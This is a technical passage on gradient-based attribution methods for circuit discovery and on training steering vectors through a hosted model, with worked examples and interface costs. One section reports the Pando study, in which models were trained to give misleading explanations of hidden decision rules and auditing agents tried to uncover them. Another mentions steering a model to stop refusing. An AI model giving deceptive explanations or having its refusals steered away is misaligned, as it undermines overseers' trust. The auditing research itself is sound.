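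That method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), avoids the problem by blending only the input embeddings. The model runs on each blended input with no edits to its internal activations, and one backward pass per input gives the gradient at every component, so the number of passes no longer depends on the model's depth. An edge's score is the same product as in plain edge attribution patching, but with the gradient averaged over the blended inputs.

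However, completeness no longer holds inside the model, because later activations usually follow a curve when the embeddings move in a straight line. In the two-step version of the small example, a₁ = 2·b₁ and a₂ = b₁·b₂. When b moves from (1, 1) to (2, 2), a goes from (2, 1) to (4, 4) and M rises from 6 to 48, a change of 42. Averaging the gradients along this path and multiplying by the total change in a gives 14 for a₁ and 27 for a₂, which add up to 41 instead of 42.

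Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, close this gap with a quantity called conductance. They multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step, and only then add up:

Σₖ ∂M(xᵏ)/∂a · (aᵏ⁺¹ − aᵏ),

where xᵏ is the k-th blended input and aᵏ the activation it produces. With small enough steps, the example gives 14 and 28, which is the full 42. More generally, the scores add up to the total effect over any set of edges that together carry everything from input to output.

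Conductance takes about as many passes as EAP-IG but requires more from the interface. With EAP-IG, the host can average the gradients over the steps and return one tensor, so the download is no larger than for attribution patching (3.9 GB for the residual stream of the 80-layer model). With conductance, the host must either compute the products itself or return the gradients and activations at every step, about 14 GB for five steps, so that the user can finish the calculation locally.

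Implementations also differ in which points they use. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the clean end of the path and stops one step short of the corrupted end, so with one step it is ordinary edge attribution patching. Wu and colleagues' formula for the same method includes the corrupted end and leaves out the clean end. In the small example, five steps give 7.2 under one convention and 7.8 under the other, against a true effect of 7.5. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) warns of a similar mismatch in the code of a public benchmark, where the one-step version differs from plain attribution patching. A host that offers only a finished EAP-IG score should document which points it uses.

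EAP-IG finds better circuits than plain attribution patching, but real patching can find better ones still. Hanna and colleagues measure a circuit's faithfulness by replacing every edge outside it with corrupted values and checking how much of the objective survives. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because the method missed the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which EAP-IG found. On the John and Mary task, both methods stalled at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

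*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges by real patching, on five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges for comparable faithfulness. On the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits limited to the size of ACDC's kept only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79% to 99%. A researcher who wants a small circuit can therefore use EAP-IG to narrow the search before running real patches.

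### Sparse autoencoder features

Single neurons are often hard to interpret, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of a large learned collection. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder turns those strengths back into an activation:

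x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i, vᵢ its direction, b a constant vector and ε the part of x that the autoencoder fails to capture.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) scored such features in Pythia-70M using integrated gradients with ten steps. Fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's behavior on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained half. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. A user with limited compute could use ten steps only there. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) reached comparable faithfulness with one altered backward pass.

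There are two ways to get the gradient for a feature. Marks and colleagues ran the autoencoder inside the model's forward pass, replacing x with the right-hand side of the equation. The value of x stays the same, but the feature strengths become part of the computation, so the backward pass reaches them. This takes two adjustments:

- The error ε must count as a constant (a stop-gradient). Code normally computes it as x minus the reconstruction, so raising a feature would lower ε by the same amount, and every feature's gradient would be zero.
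- The backward pass must copy the gradient from the rebuilt x straight to the original x. With ε held constant, the gradient would otherwise reach earlier layers only through the encoder and come out wrong there.

The other way leaves the model alone. The host returns the gradient at x, and the user multiplies it by the decoder direction:

∂M/∂fᵢ = ∇ₓM·vᵢ.

By the chain rule, the two routes agree exactly if the spliced version includes ε and makes both adjustments. They disagree if the host runs the model on the reconstruction without ε, because the later layers then start from a different value. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, ε accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

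The agreement extends to integrated gradients if all the features and ε move along the path together. Because the decoder only adds and scales, decoding a blend of two sets of features and errors gives the same vector as blending the two activations. The user can therefore request gradients at blends of x and x′, average them, and apply the decoder locally, without sending the autoencoder to the host.

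The client-side route avoids a large upload. Marks and colleagues trained 64 features for every entry of the activation. At that ratio, an autoencoder for a residual stream of 8,192 numbers has 524,288 features and about 8.6 billion parameters, or 17 GB for a single hook point. The client also downloads only 8,192 numbers per position, which contain the same information as half a million feature gradients.

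Scoring an edge from one feature to a later one is harder, because the user has to differentiate the later feature's strength, which the encoder computes. Either the encoder must run on the host, or the host must accept, at the later hook point, a seed gradient that the user builds from the encoder's weights for that feature.

### Choosing the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that carries no signal and gives a model score near zero, such as a black image. For text, they use embeddings of all zeros. This is not a valid input, but they argue that training leaves unimportant words with small embeddings, so an all-zero embedding represents a completely unimportant word. In a translation model, they keep the embeddings of the start and end markers and set the rest to zero.

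Circuit studies mostly use a corrupted prompt as the baseline instead of zeros. An entry that is the same in both inputs then gets a score of zero, because the score is scaled by the difference between them. If the only change is that "Sally" replaces the second "John", that one position gets the full 3 points of logit difference and "Mary" gets none, even though the model could hardly answer "Mary" without reading it. A baseline of zeros would spread the credit over the whole sentence.

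Zero can be a poor baseline for internal activations because a neuron's normal value may be far from zero. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) defends it for features, however, because a feature is nonzero only when it contributes something beyond the average activation. Marks and colleagues use a zero baseline for features whenever they have a single prompt and no natural counterpart. A host that only blends between two prompts can't support a zero baseline for either activations or features. For features, the far end of the path is the constant vector b, which the user has to supply.

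The baseline also affects how many steps are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the total of the scores within 5% of the true change, and 100 to 1,000 for the translation model. They advise adding steps until the total approximately matches the true change. Hanna and colleagues used five steps and found that three would have been enough. They suggest two reasons: finding a circuit may not require accurate scores, and two prompts that differ in one word are probably much closer together than a photograph and a black image.

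### How stable the circuits are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when the prompts are resampled. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks. For each, they made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 0.56, below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

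Changing the settings reduced the overlap more. On the year-completion task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, it fell to 0.086 when they changed how they combined scores across prompts and what they patched in. But these circuits are tiny, with 10 and 28 edges, so the overlap could not have exceeded 0.36, and a few borderline edges can change it a lot. On the John and Mary task, all seven circuits they compared for this model gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. When circuits match the model this poorly, disagreement between them is weaker evidence against the method.

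Some of the variation comes from the model itself, and better gradients can remove only the rest. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small by real patching, the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With plain attribution patching, the variation often exceeded the average.

The compute these checks require depends on what the host returns. If it returns a score for each prompt, the user can draw all 100 datasets from the stored scores without running the model again, whereas a dataset average alone would require a new run for each draw. Per-prompt scores also let the user discard components whose contributions are unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) lists this among the approaches that worked best in a competition to locate circuits.

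Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each set. Circuits chosen by conductance overlapped across sets at least as much as those chosen by EAP-IG, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

It does not help when the wording changes. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, Wu and colleagues found that the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Méloux and colleagues had reported an average overlap of 0.80 after paraphrasing, but they did not paraphrase that task. Wu and colleagues also compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and an average over mixed templates can look stable even if it describes none of them well.

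## Attribution corrections that change or repeat the backward pass

Integrated gradients needs more gradients than attribution patching, but each one is an ordinary gradient. Several newer methods correct attribution patching in ways that an interface for ordinary gradients may not support. Some change how the backward pass propagates gradients, and one differentiates the gradient itself. Another uses the ordinary gradient and corrects its errors with a few real patches.

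| Method | What it changes | What the host must allow | Passes on the clean prompt, for an 80-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDrop | Blocks the gradient through one layer at a time | Writing a layer's output back as a constant | 1 forward, 80 backward |
| RelP | Treats some internal values as constants | Stop-gradients inside layers, or a built-in option | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| GIM | Also flattens the attention weights during the backward pass | Custom backward code for attention | 1 forward, 1 backward |
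| Hessian-vector correction | Differentiates the gradient | A second backward pass through the first | 1 forward and 2 backward per component |
| Correction by exact measurements | Adds real patches | Forward edits | 1 forward, 1 backward, and 256 patches per layer |

### Blocking the gradient one layer at a time

An activation can affect the objective by several routes, and the effects can have opposite signs. Suppose patching a neuron in layer 5 of a 12-layer model raises M by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through layer 9, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the effect through layer 9 by a quarter, the estimate is 5 − 5 = 0, and the neuron falls to the bottom of the ranking.

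GradDrop, the second correction in Kramár and colleagues' AtP\*, breaks up such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. The final score is

1/(L − 1) · Σₗ |Δ̂ₗ|,

where Δ̂ₗ is the attribution patching estimate with layer l blocked. The divisor is L − 1 because blocking a component's own layer always gives it an estimate of zero. In the example, blocking layer 9 gives 5 and blocking any other layer gives 0, so the score is 5/11, or about 0.45. That is still too low, but the neuron is no longer at the bottom.

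In Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that attribution patching had missed on a prompt about cities and countries. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop mainly for single pairs of prompts, because cancellations depend on the exact prompts and averaging over many pairs already removes much of the problem.

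A user can block a layer's gradient without a special host feature by making a forward edit that overwrites the layer's output with its own clean value. The model's prediction stays the same, but the overwritten value no longer depends on anything earlier, so no gradient passes through it. This requires a hook point at the layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. If the only hook point is the residual stream after the layer, the edit also blocks the gradient that bypasses the layer.

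All the backward passes can share one forward pass, but only if the host keeps that pass's intermediate values. Otherwise, 80 layers also require 80 forward passes. A host that plans the whole sweep can roughly halve the backward work, because blocking layer 30 leaves the gradients above layer 30 unchanged. The host should also combine the results itself, because residual-stream gradients for the 80-layer model take up 1.3 GB per backward pass, or about 105 GB to download for all 80.

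### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) uses a single backward pass but changes the propagation rules for each type of layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took these rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a model's output score among its inputs while keeping the total the same from layer to layer. RelP uses attribution patching's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient computed in the modified backward pass.

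| Part of the model | RelP's rule for the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Normalization layers | Treat the number the layer divides by as a constant |
| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants |
| GELU and SiLU activation functions | Treat the factor that multiplies the input as a constant |
| Gated MLP layers, which multiply two values together | Halve the gradient |
| Linear layers | Use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise or favors positive contributions |

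The GELU function shows why a constant can work better than the true derivative. It computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At x = −1, the output is −0.159 and the slope is −0.083. If a patch raises x to 0, the output rises by 0.159, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.083. RelP holds Φ(−1) = 0.159 constant and uses it as the slope, which gives the exact rise of 0.159.

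Normalization layers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size before each attention and MLP layer reads it. Take a simplified version that divides a vector by its length, and patch (3, 4) to (5, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so the normalized vector changes by (0.4, −0.8). Holding the divisor constant gives an estimate of (2, −4)/5, which is exactly right. The ordinary gradient gives (0.64, −0.48) because it includes the effect of a change in length that doesn't occur. Kramár and colleagues note that two prompts often give residual streams of similar size that point in different directions, which is when a constant divisor works well.

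The rule for gated layers, which halves the gradient, can make an estimate better or worse. In the small example, M = 3·a₁·a₂ at (2, 1), patching both entries to zero lowers M by 6. The gradient (3, 6) predicts a drop of 12 because it counts the product once for each factor, so halving it gives the right answer. But adding (1, 0.5) to the entries raises M by 7.5, and the halved gradient predicts a rise of 3, while the ordinary gradient predicts 6. RelP's rules divide up a total, as if the patch removed everything, but RelP applies them to differences between two prompts. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether its scores match the effects of real patches.

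Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested this on 100 pairs of John and Mary prompts in eight models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they correlated the estimated effects with the effects of real patches. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with attribution patching and 0.956 with RelP. RelP also did much better on the residual stream, but the gains on attention outputs were smaller. A correlation doesn't depend on scale, so these results support RelP's ranking of components more than the size of its scores.

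To offer RelP, a host must support stop-gradients inside layers. Hook points at layer outputs aren't enough, because the divisor of a normalization layer and the factor Φ(x) are computed inside the layers and never output. A host that runs users' code could let them rewrite these operations. Otherwise, the host needs a server option that applies RelP's rules, and must adapt that option to each model architecture.

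The attention rule is the easiest to support. Attention weights depend only on the queries and keys, so blocking the gradient there has the same effect as holding the weights constant. This also works with fused attention code, which never stores the weights. However, the rule gives every query and key a score of zero, so researchers can't use RelP to learn why a head attends to a particular token.

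### Keeping the gradient through attention

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* proposes Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a set of rules that keeps gradients flowing through the queries and keys. GIM also holds the normalization divisor constant and halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two computed values, including queries with keys and attention weights with value vectors.

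Its third change deals with attention scores that back each other up. The derivative of the objective with respect to attention score j is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the attention weight on position k and gₖ is the gradient at that weight. When two positions share almost all the attention and supply the same information, gⱼ and gₖ are equal for those two and the sum nearly vanishes. For example, attention scores of 6, 6 and 0 give weights of 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001. If g is 1 at the first two positions and 0 at the third, the derivative for the first score is 0.0006, even though the output depends entirely on those two positions.

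During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature by first dividing the scores by a number above 1. Dividing by 2 raises the third weight to 0.024, and the formula then gives 0.012, about twenty times as much. This approximates what would happen if a patch lowered several attention scores at once. The forward pass keeps the normal softmax, so the host needs attention code that uses different weights in the two passes, which would mean rewriting fused attention code.

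GIM led the circuit-finding track of a public benchmark, but Zhang and Wang found that it is often less accurate than plain attribution patching at estimating the effect of patching one head. For the five heads with the largest true effects, GIM's error was significantly higher on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The two results are compatible because GIM estimates the effect of changing several interacting parts together, not the effect of patching one head at a time.

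The choice of backward rules can therefore change which parts of a model a researcher reports as important. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran RelP and EAP-IG, the version of integrated gradients that blends input embeddings, on the same prompts in five models. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and the resulting circuits had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. A host that offers altered rules should state which ones it applied and let users request the ordinary gradient for comparison.

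### Adding the second derivative

Changed rules replace the gradient with something that may fit large patches better. The alternative is to keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a)·δ + ½·δᵀHδ,

where δ is the patch and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. For a vector of 8,192 numbers, H has 67 million entries. Zhang and Wang avoid computing it by using a Hessian-vector product, Hδ, which has only as many entries as δ:

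1. Compute the gradient g = ∇M(a), and keep a record of how each entry of g depends on a.
2. Multiply g by the patch to get the single number g·δ, with δ held constant.
3. Differentiate g·δ with respect to a. The result is Hδ.
4. Add half of δ·(Hδ) to the attribution patching score.

In the small example, the gradient is (3·a₂, 3·a₁) and the patch is (1, 0.5), so

g·δ = 3·a₂ + 1.5·a₁.

Its derivatives with respect to a₁ and a₂ are 1.5 and 3, so Hδ = (1.5, 3). The dot product with the patch is 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and half of that is 1.5. Adding this to the first-order estimate of 6 gives 7.5, which is exact.

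The correction is exact here because M is quadratic. For other functions, it can fail when the patch is large. For the saturated attention head from the section on attribution patching, the gradient predicted a drop in weight of 0.003 instead of 0.88. Adding the second derivative raises the prediction only to 0.02, because the curve is nearly flat at the starting point.

In the opposite direction, where the score difference rises from −2 to 8, the correction overshoots. The true rise is 0.88, the gradient predicts 1.05, and the second-order estimate is 5.05. The estimate is too high because the curve bends upward at −2 and the formula treats that curvature as constant.

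Zhang and Wang reduce this problem by dividing the patch into K equal sub-steps. They set the activation to its value at the start of each sub-step, apply the second-order formula there, and add up the results. If the second derivative changes at a bounded rate along the path, the largest possible error falls as 1/K². In the overshooting example, five sub-steps give 0.92.

They tested the correction on attention heads, using the log-probability of the correct token as the objective. The corrupted prompts had the names swapped in the John and Mary task and a random token in the third position in the other tasks. The errors in the table are for the five heads with the largest true effects, measured as before.

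| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five sub-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, John and Mary | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, the single step more than doubled the error, because the patches changed the activations too much for one expansion to be accurate. On factual recall, five sub-steps cut the error by a little over a fifth on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but by less than a tenth on the other three models tested. Part of the remaining error may come from something other than curvature. Integrated gradients on a single head should become exact as the number of steps grows, but on the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M its error rose from 17.26% with 10 steps to 18.47% with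 35.

For neurons, the choice of hook point affects the error more than the second-derivative correction does. In Pythia-410M, the correction cut the typical error from 35.2% to 11.7% for neurons hooked before the activation function, but only from 4.3% to 4.0% for neurons hooked after it. Most users therefore don't need the second backward pass if the host exposes neurons after the activation function.

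### What double differentiation requires

To compute Hδ, the host must differentiate through its own backward pass. In PyTorch, one extra setting makes the first backward pass record its operations so that this is possible. The record takes up memory, and the host's fast attention code may not support the second differentiation, because programmers often write that code's backward pass by hand without supplying a derivative for the pass itself. On Pythia-410M, the full calculation took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. A user can't make the correction from a neuron's activation function alone, since most of the curvature comes from later layers. When Zhang and Wang tried this, the error exceeded 750%.

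The compute required also depends on how many components share a calculation. Zhang and Wang estimated 25 GPU-days per task for integrated gradients by assuming a separate calculation for each head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps per head require 10,240 backward passes for each prompt. They also count ten backward passes per head for the second-order method with five sub-steps. By that count, the two methods need the same number of backward passes, so any saving has to come from correcting many heads at once.

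Their appendix describes such a shortcut, in which one Hessian-vector product covers all the heads and each head's correction comes from its own entries. This can add an unneeded correction, as the small example shows. If a₁ and a₂ are separate components, patching only a₁, from 2 to 3, has a true effect of 3. The gradient gives exactly 3, so no correction is needed. But the shared product was Hδ = (1.5, 3), so the shortcut would add a correction of ½ × 1 × 1.5 = 0.75 for a₁, raising the estimate to 3.75. The extra 0.75 comes from the interaction with the patch to a₂, which is absent when only a₁ is patched.

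Zhang and colleagues explain that flipping the signs of the patches at random removes these interactions on average. The entry for a₁ contributes 1.5 when both patches are positive and −1.5 when the sign of the second patch is flipped, so the average is the correct value of 0. A model with many interacting components may need many such runs to get a good average. A host that offers a batched correction should state whether it includes interactions, and a user who wants exact corrections for single components should request each one separately.

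Zhang and Wang also define a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate, which can show which components need more sub-steps. In GPT-2, it flagged the repeated-name head that attribution patching had ranked 27th instead of 7th, and a single second-order step moved the head up to 12th. Computing the score requires the second-order term, so users still need the first Hessian-vector product. At the recommended threshold on Pythia-410M, the score caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the components it flagged had errors that large.

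### Replacing the second derivative with two gradients

A user whose host doesn't support double differentiation can estimate Hδ from two ordinary gradients, one at the original activation and one a fraction ε of the way along the patch:

Hδ ≈ (∇M(a + εδ) − ∇M(a)) / ε.

In the small example with ε = 1, the gradients are (4.5, 9) and (3, 6). Their difference is (1.5, 3), which is exactly Hδ. With ε = 1, the corrected score always equals the patch multiplied by the average of the gradients at its two ends.

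This substitution requires only forward edits and ordinary gradients. It works when the second derivative is nearly constant between the two points, which favors a small ε. But a small ε also makes the two gradients nearly equal, so rounding can erase their difference. Suppose the host returns gradients in bfloat16, a common two-byte format that can't represent any number between 3 and about 3.016. With ε = 0.001, the first entry of the gradient rises from 3 to 3.0015, which rounds back to 3, and the estimated curvature is zero. The host should therefore offer to compute and return these gradients as four-byte numbers, since converting them afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. Zhang and Wang kept all their gradients in the four-byte format.

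They report that the version based on differences failed on the John and Mary task in Pythia-410M, with or without a third-order term, though both variants worked on tasks with small patches. The exact second derivative also failed on the John and Mary task with a single step. The size of the patch is therefore the likely cause, and a host would not have solved the problem by offering double differentiation.

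For large patches, a user can take ordinary gradients at several points, as integrated gradients does. At ten backward passes per head, five second-order sub-steps and ten steps of integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine combinations of model and task, and the second-order method was more accurate on the other two by 0.34 and 0.22 percentage points. A host can therefore leave out double differentiation with little loss of accuracy if it supports forward edits and ordinary gradients at edited values.

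### Correcting scores with real patches

Guided-AP, Zhang and colleagues' correction by exact measurements, also needs only forward edits and ordinary gradients. They measure the typical error in a sample of neurons and use it to correct the rest. To choose the sample, they rank the neurons in a layer by the size of their scores, divide the ranking into eight equal groups and draw the same number from each. Samples of 32 or 64 neurons captured most of the benefit. They use the remainder of the 256 patches per layer on the neurons with the highest scores.

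The sample has to represent the unmeasured neurons. Zhang and colleagues tried taking the typical error among the top-ranked neurons, which had already been patched, and applying it to all the others. This raised the total error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, compared with leaving the other scores uncorrected. On the John and Mary task in Gemma-2-9B, the error nearly doubled.

How much time the correction saves depends on the task. To bring the error on Gemma-2-9B below 1% of the total effect:

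- On the John and Mary task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer, while patching from the top of the ranking took 16.4 seconds.
- On subject–verb agreement, patching only the 32 highest-scoring neurons was enough and took 0.4 seconds, against 1.3 for Guided-AP.
- On factual recall, Guided-AP stopped at 1.2% and missed the target. Patching alone reached it after 5,664 patches per layer, out of 14,336 neurons.

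On a smaller set of 30 prompts, Guided-AP also had lower error than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested. This comparison covers only neurons, so it doesn't show which method is best for attention heads or whole layers.

At 256 patches per layer, the 80-layer model would need 20,480 patches for one prompt. Each patch returns a single number, so the download is tiny, but sending each patch as a separate request would be slow. The host should accept a list of edits and run them in batches, starting each run at the edited layer, because a patch can't affect earlier layers.

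Corrections learned on some prompts can increase errors when applied to others. The method that cut errors on factual questions by 75% to 79% raised them by 52% on the John and Mary task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect their measurements were unrepresentative because they had measured the heads with the largest scores on each prompt. Where the correction helped, it had to be applied to an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as learning it had taken. For a few dozen prompts, patching the top-scoring heads directly is the better choice.

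### Whether attribution helps an auditor

Agreement with real patches doesn't guarantee that attribution scores will help someone work out what a model is doing. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, tested this with 720 fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2-2B, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule. A typical model reads ten facts about a car, called fields, such as its color, price and horsepower, and answers whether to buy it. The rule depends on only one to four of these fields.

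A third of the models were trained to explain their decisions correctly, a third to cite irrelevant fields, and a third to give no explanation. An auditing agent made up of two language models then received ten inputs with the audited model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool. The agent's first model inferred a rule, and its second used the rule to predict the audited model's answers on 90 new inputs.

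The gradient tool differentiated the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" with respect to the input embeddings, then combined the results for each field. The RelP tool used the altered backward pass for the same purpose. A third option had no access to the model's internals and prompted the model to continue its answer after "because". The table gives the percentage of new answers that the agent predicted correctly.

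| What the agent received | No explanation training | Correct explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Examples and RelP scores | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Asking the model worked best when it explained itself correctly. When explanations were missing or misleading, gradients raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and RelP raised it by 4 to 5. The other tools, including sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing, gave no reliable benefit.

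RelP helped more with finding the relevant fields than with predicting answers. On models with no explanation training, it raised the F1 score for naming the right fields, which penalizes both missed and wrongly named ones, from 61.6% to 78.4%, compared with 73.6% for ordinary gradients. To predict the answers, the agent also has to work out the thresholds, such as the price above which the model's answer is no. With rules that used four fields, no tool raised accuracy above 61%.

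RelP's lead over the examples-only agent was largest when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it grew to about 10 points on the models with missing or misleading explanations.

Better use of the same examples can achieve much of this gain. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that generates decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. Without access to the model's internals, it predicted 78.5% of answers correctly on the models with misleading explanations, almost as many as the agent with RelP. However, the program was designed for hidden rules that are decision trees, and an auditor of a real model would not know the form of the rule. It was also worse at identifying the relevant fields, with an F1 score of 70.7% on those models against RelP's 75.6%.

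## Training a steering vector through a hosted model

Gradient-based attribution methods explain an output that the model has already produced. The same gradients can also guide a search for an internal change that makes the model answer differently. The simplest such change is a steering vector, a single vector that the software adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer, usually at every token position, without changing the weights. With a suitable vector, a model might express more doubt or stop refusing certain requests.

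### Vectors that need no gradients

Many researchers compute a steering vector by running the model on texts that show a behavior and texts that don't, then subtracting the second group's average activation from the first's. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes a common version, in which each pair of texts shares a multiple-choice question and differs only in the answer, "(A)" or "(B)". The researcher reads the activations at the answer letter. When a behavior has no matching opposite, Venhoff and colleagues subtract the average activation over all their texts instead.

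This calculation only requires the host to return activations, or just the two averages. But it doesn't involve testing how the vector affects the model's output. In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2-7b-chat whether to report a buried treasure or keep it secret, appended the answer "(A)" for keeping it secret, and added an averaged vector for wealth-seeking. The model still advised against claiming the gold. The activation at the letter evidently did not represent the behavior the letter stood for.

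### One training step

Training avoids this problem because its objective can measure the output directly. Suppose the user wants to make a particular response more likely:

1. The user chooses a layer and a starting vector v, often all zeros.
2. The host runs the prompt and the target response as a single text, adding v to the residual stream at that layer.
3. The later layers compute the logits, and the host adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens to get the objective M.
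4. A backward pass from M to the steered layer gives the gradient with respect to v.
5. The user or the host moves v a small step along the gradient and returns to step 2.

The model doesn't have to generate any text, because one forward pass scores every token of a given response.

Step 4 needs no new kind of derivative. At each steered position t, the edited activation is hₜ + v, so a small change in v changes all the steered activations by the same amount. By the chain rule,

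∂M/∂v = Σₜ gₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient at position t. If the edit adds α·v, where α sets the strength, the sum is multiplied by α.

In a small example, two positions have activations (2, 1) and (1, 1), and M is the sum of 3·a₁·a₂ over both. With v = (0, 0), M is 9 and the gradients are (3, 6) and (3, 3), which sum to (6, 9). A step of 0.01 times this sum gives v = (0.06, 0.09) and raises M to 10.20. At the new activations, the gradients sum to (6.54, 9.36), so the next step goes in a slightly different direction.

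A researcher can therefore train a steering vector if the host lets a single request edit activations during the forward pass and return activation gradients. If the host returns gradients but accepts no edits, the researcher can compute only the first update to a vector that starts at zero.

As with batches of patches, the host can save the residual stream at the edited layer and start each run from that layer. For a vector halfway up the model, this skips about half of each forward pass.

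### Returning the sum over positions

If a model's residual stream has 8,192 numbers per position and a text has 500 steered positions, the gradients at those positions take up 16.4 MB at four bytes per number, and their sum takes up 33 KB.

The difference adds up over a training run. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained each vector on 72 pairs of responses, in batches of 6 or 12, for 6 to 18 passes through the data, or 36 to 216 updates. With 500 positions per response, 216 updates on batches of 6 pairs would require downloading about 42 GB of separate gradients. If the host sums the gradients over both positions and the batch, the download falls to 7 MB.

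The host should sum the gradients in float32 even if the model runs in bfloat16. In bfloat16, adding 1 to a running total 500 times gives 256, because 257 rounds back down to 256.

The user must also be able to choose which positions to steer. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains vectors for use on the prompt alone, so the sum Σₜ gₜ should leave out the response positions. The method also trains the strength α, which requires no extra data from the host because the derivative with respect to α is the dot product of v with the same sum.

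### Objectives

Researchers train steering vectors on several kinds of objective, and each kind requires different runs of the model. The table shows the number of runs for one training example in one update. The host can compute the values in the last column once and reuse them.

| Objective | Runs with the edit | Values needed from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of a target response | 1 | None |
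| Preference between two responses (BiPO) | 2 | Log-probability of each response |
| Preference in both directions (RePS) | 4 | Log-probability of each response |
| Divergence from the unsteered model | 1 | Its full prediction at every position |
| Change in a later layer | 1, stopping at that layer | Activations at that layer |

**Preference losses** compare a response that shows the behavior with one that doesn't. Cao and colleagues' method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), measures how much the vector has raised the log-probability of each response above its unsteered value. If z is the rise for the wanted response minus the rise for the other, the loss is

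−log σ(βz), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Its gradient with respect to v is

−β·σ(−βz)·(G₁ − G₂),

where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. The factor σ(−βz) starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when βz reaches 3, so pairs that the vector already separates well have little further influence. At random, some updates subtract the vector and swap the two responses, which trains −v to produce the opposite behavior.

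Reference-free preference steering (RePS), an alternative from Wu, Yu and colleagues, divides each response's log-probability by the response's length instead of comparing it with the unsteered log-probability. It gives more weight to the wanted response if the unsteered model assigns it a low probability. Despite the method's name, computing that weight still requires running each response once through the unsteered model.

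RePS also trains the vector to suppress a concept. For this part of the loss, the edit removes the vector's direction w from each activation h that points along it:

h − (max(h·w, 0)/‖w‖²)·w.

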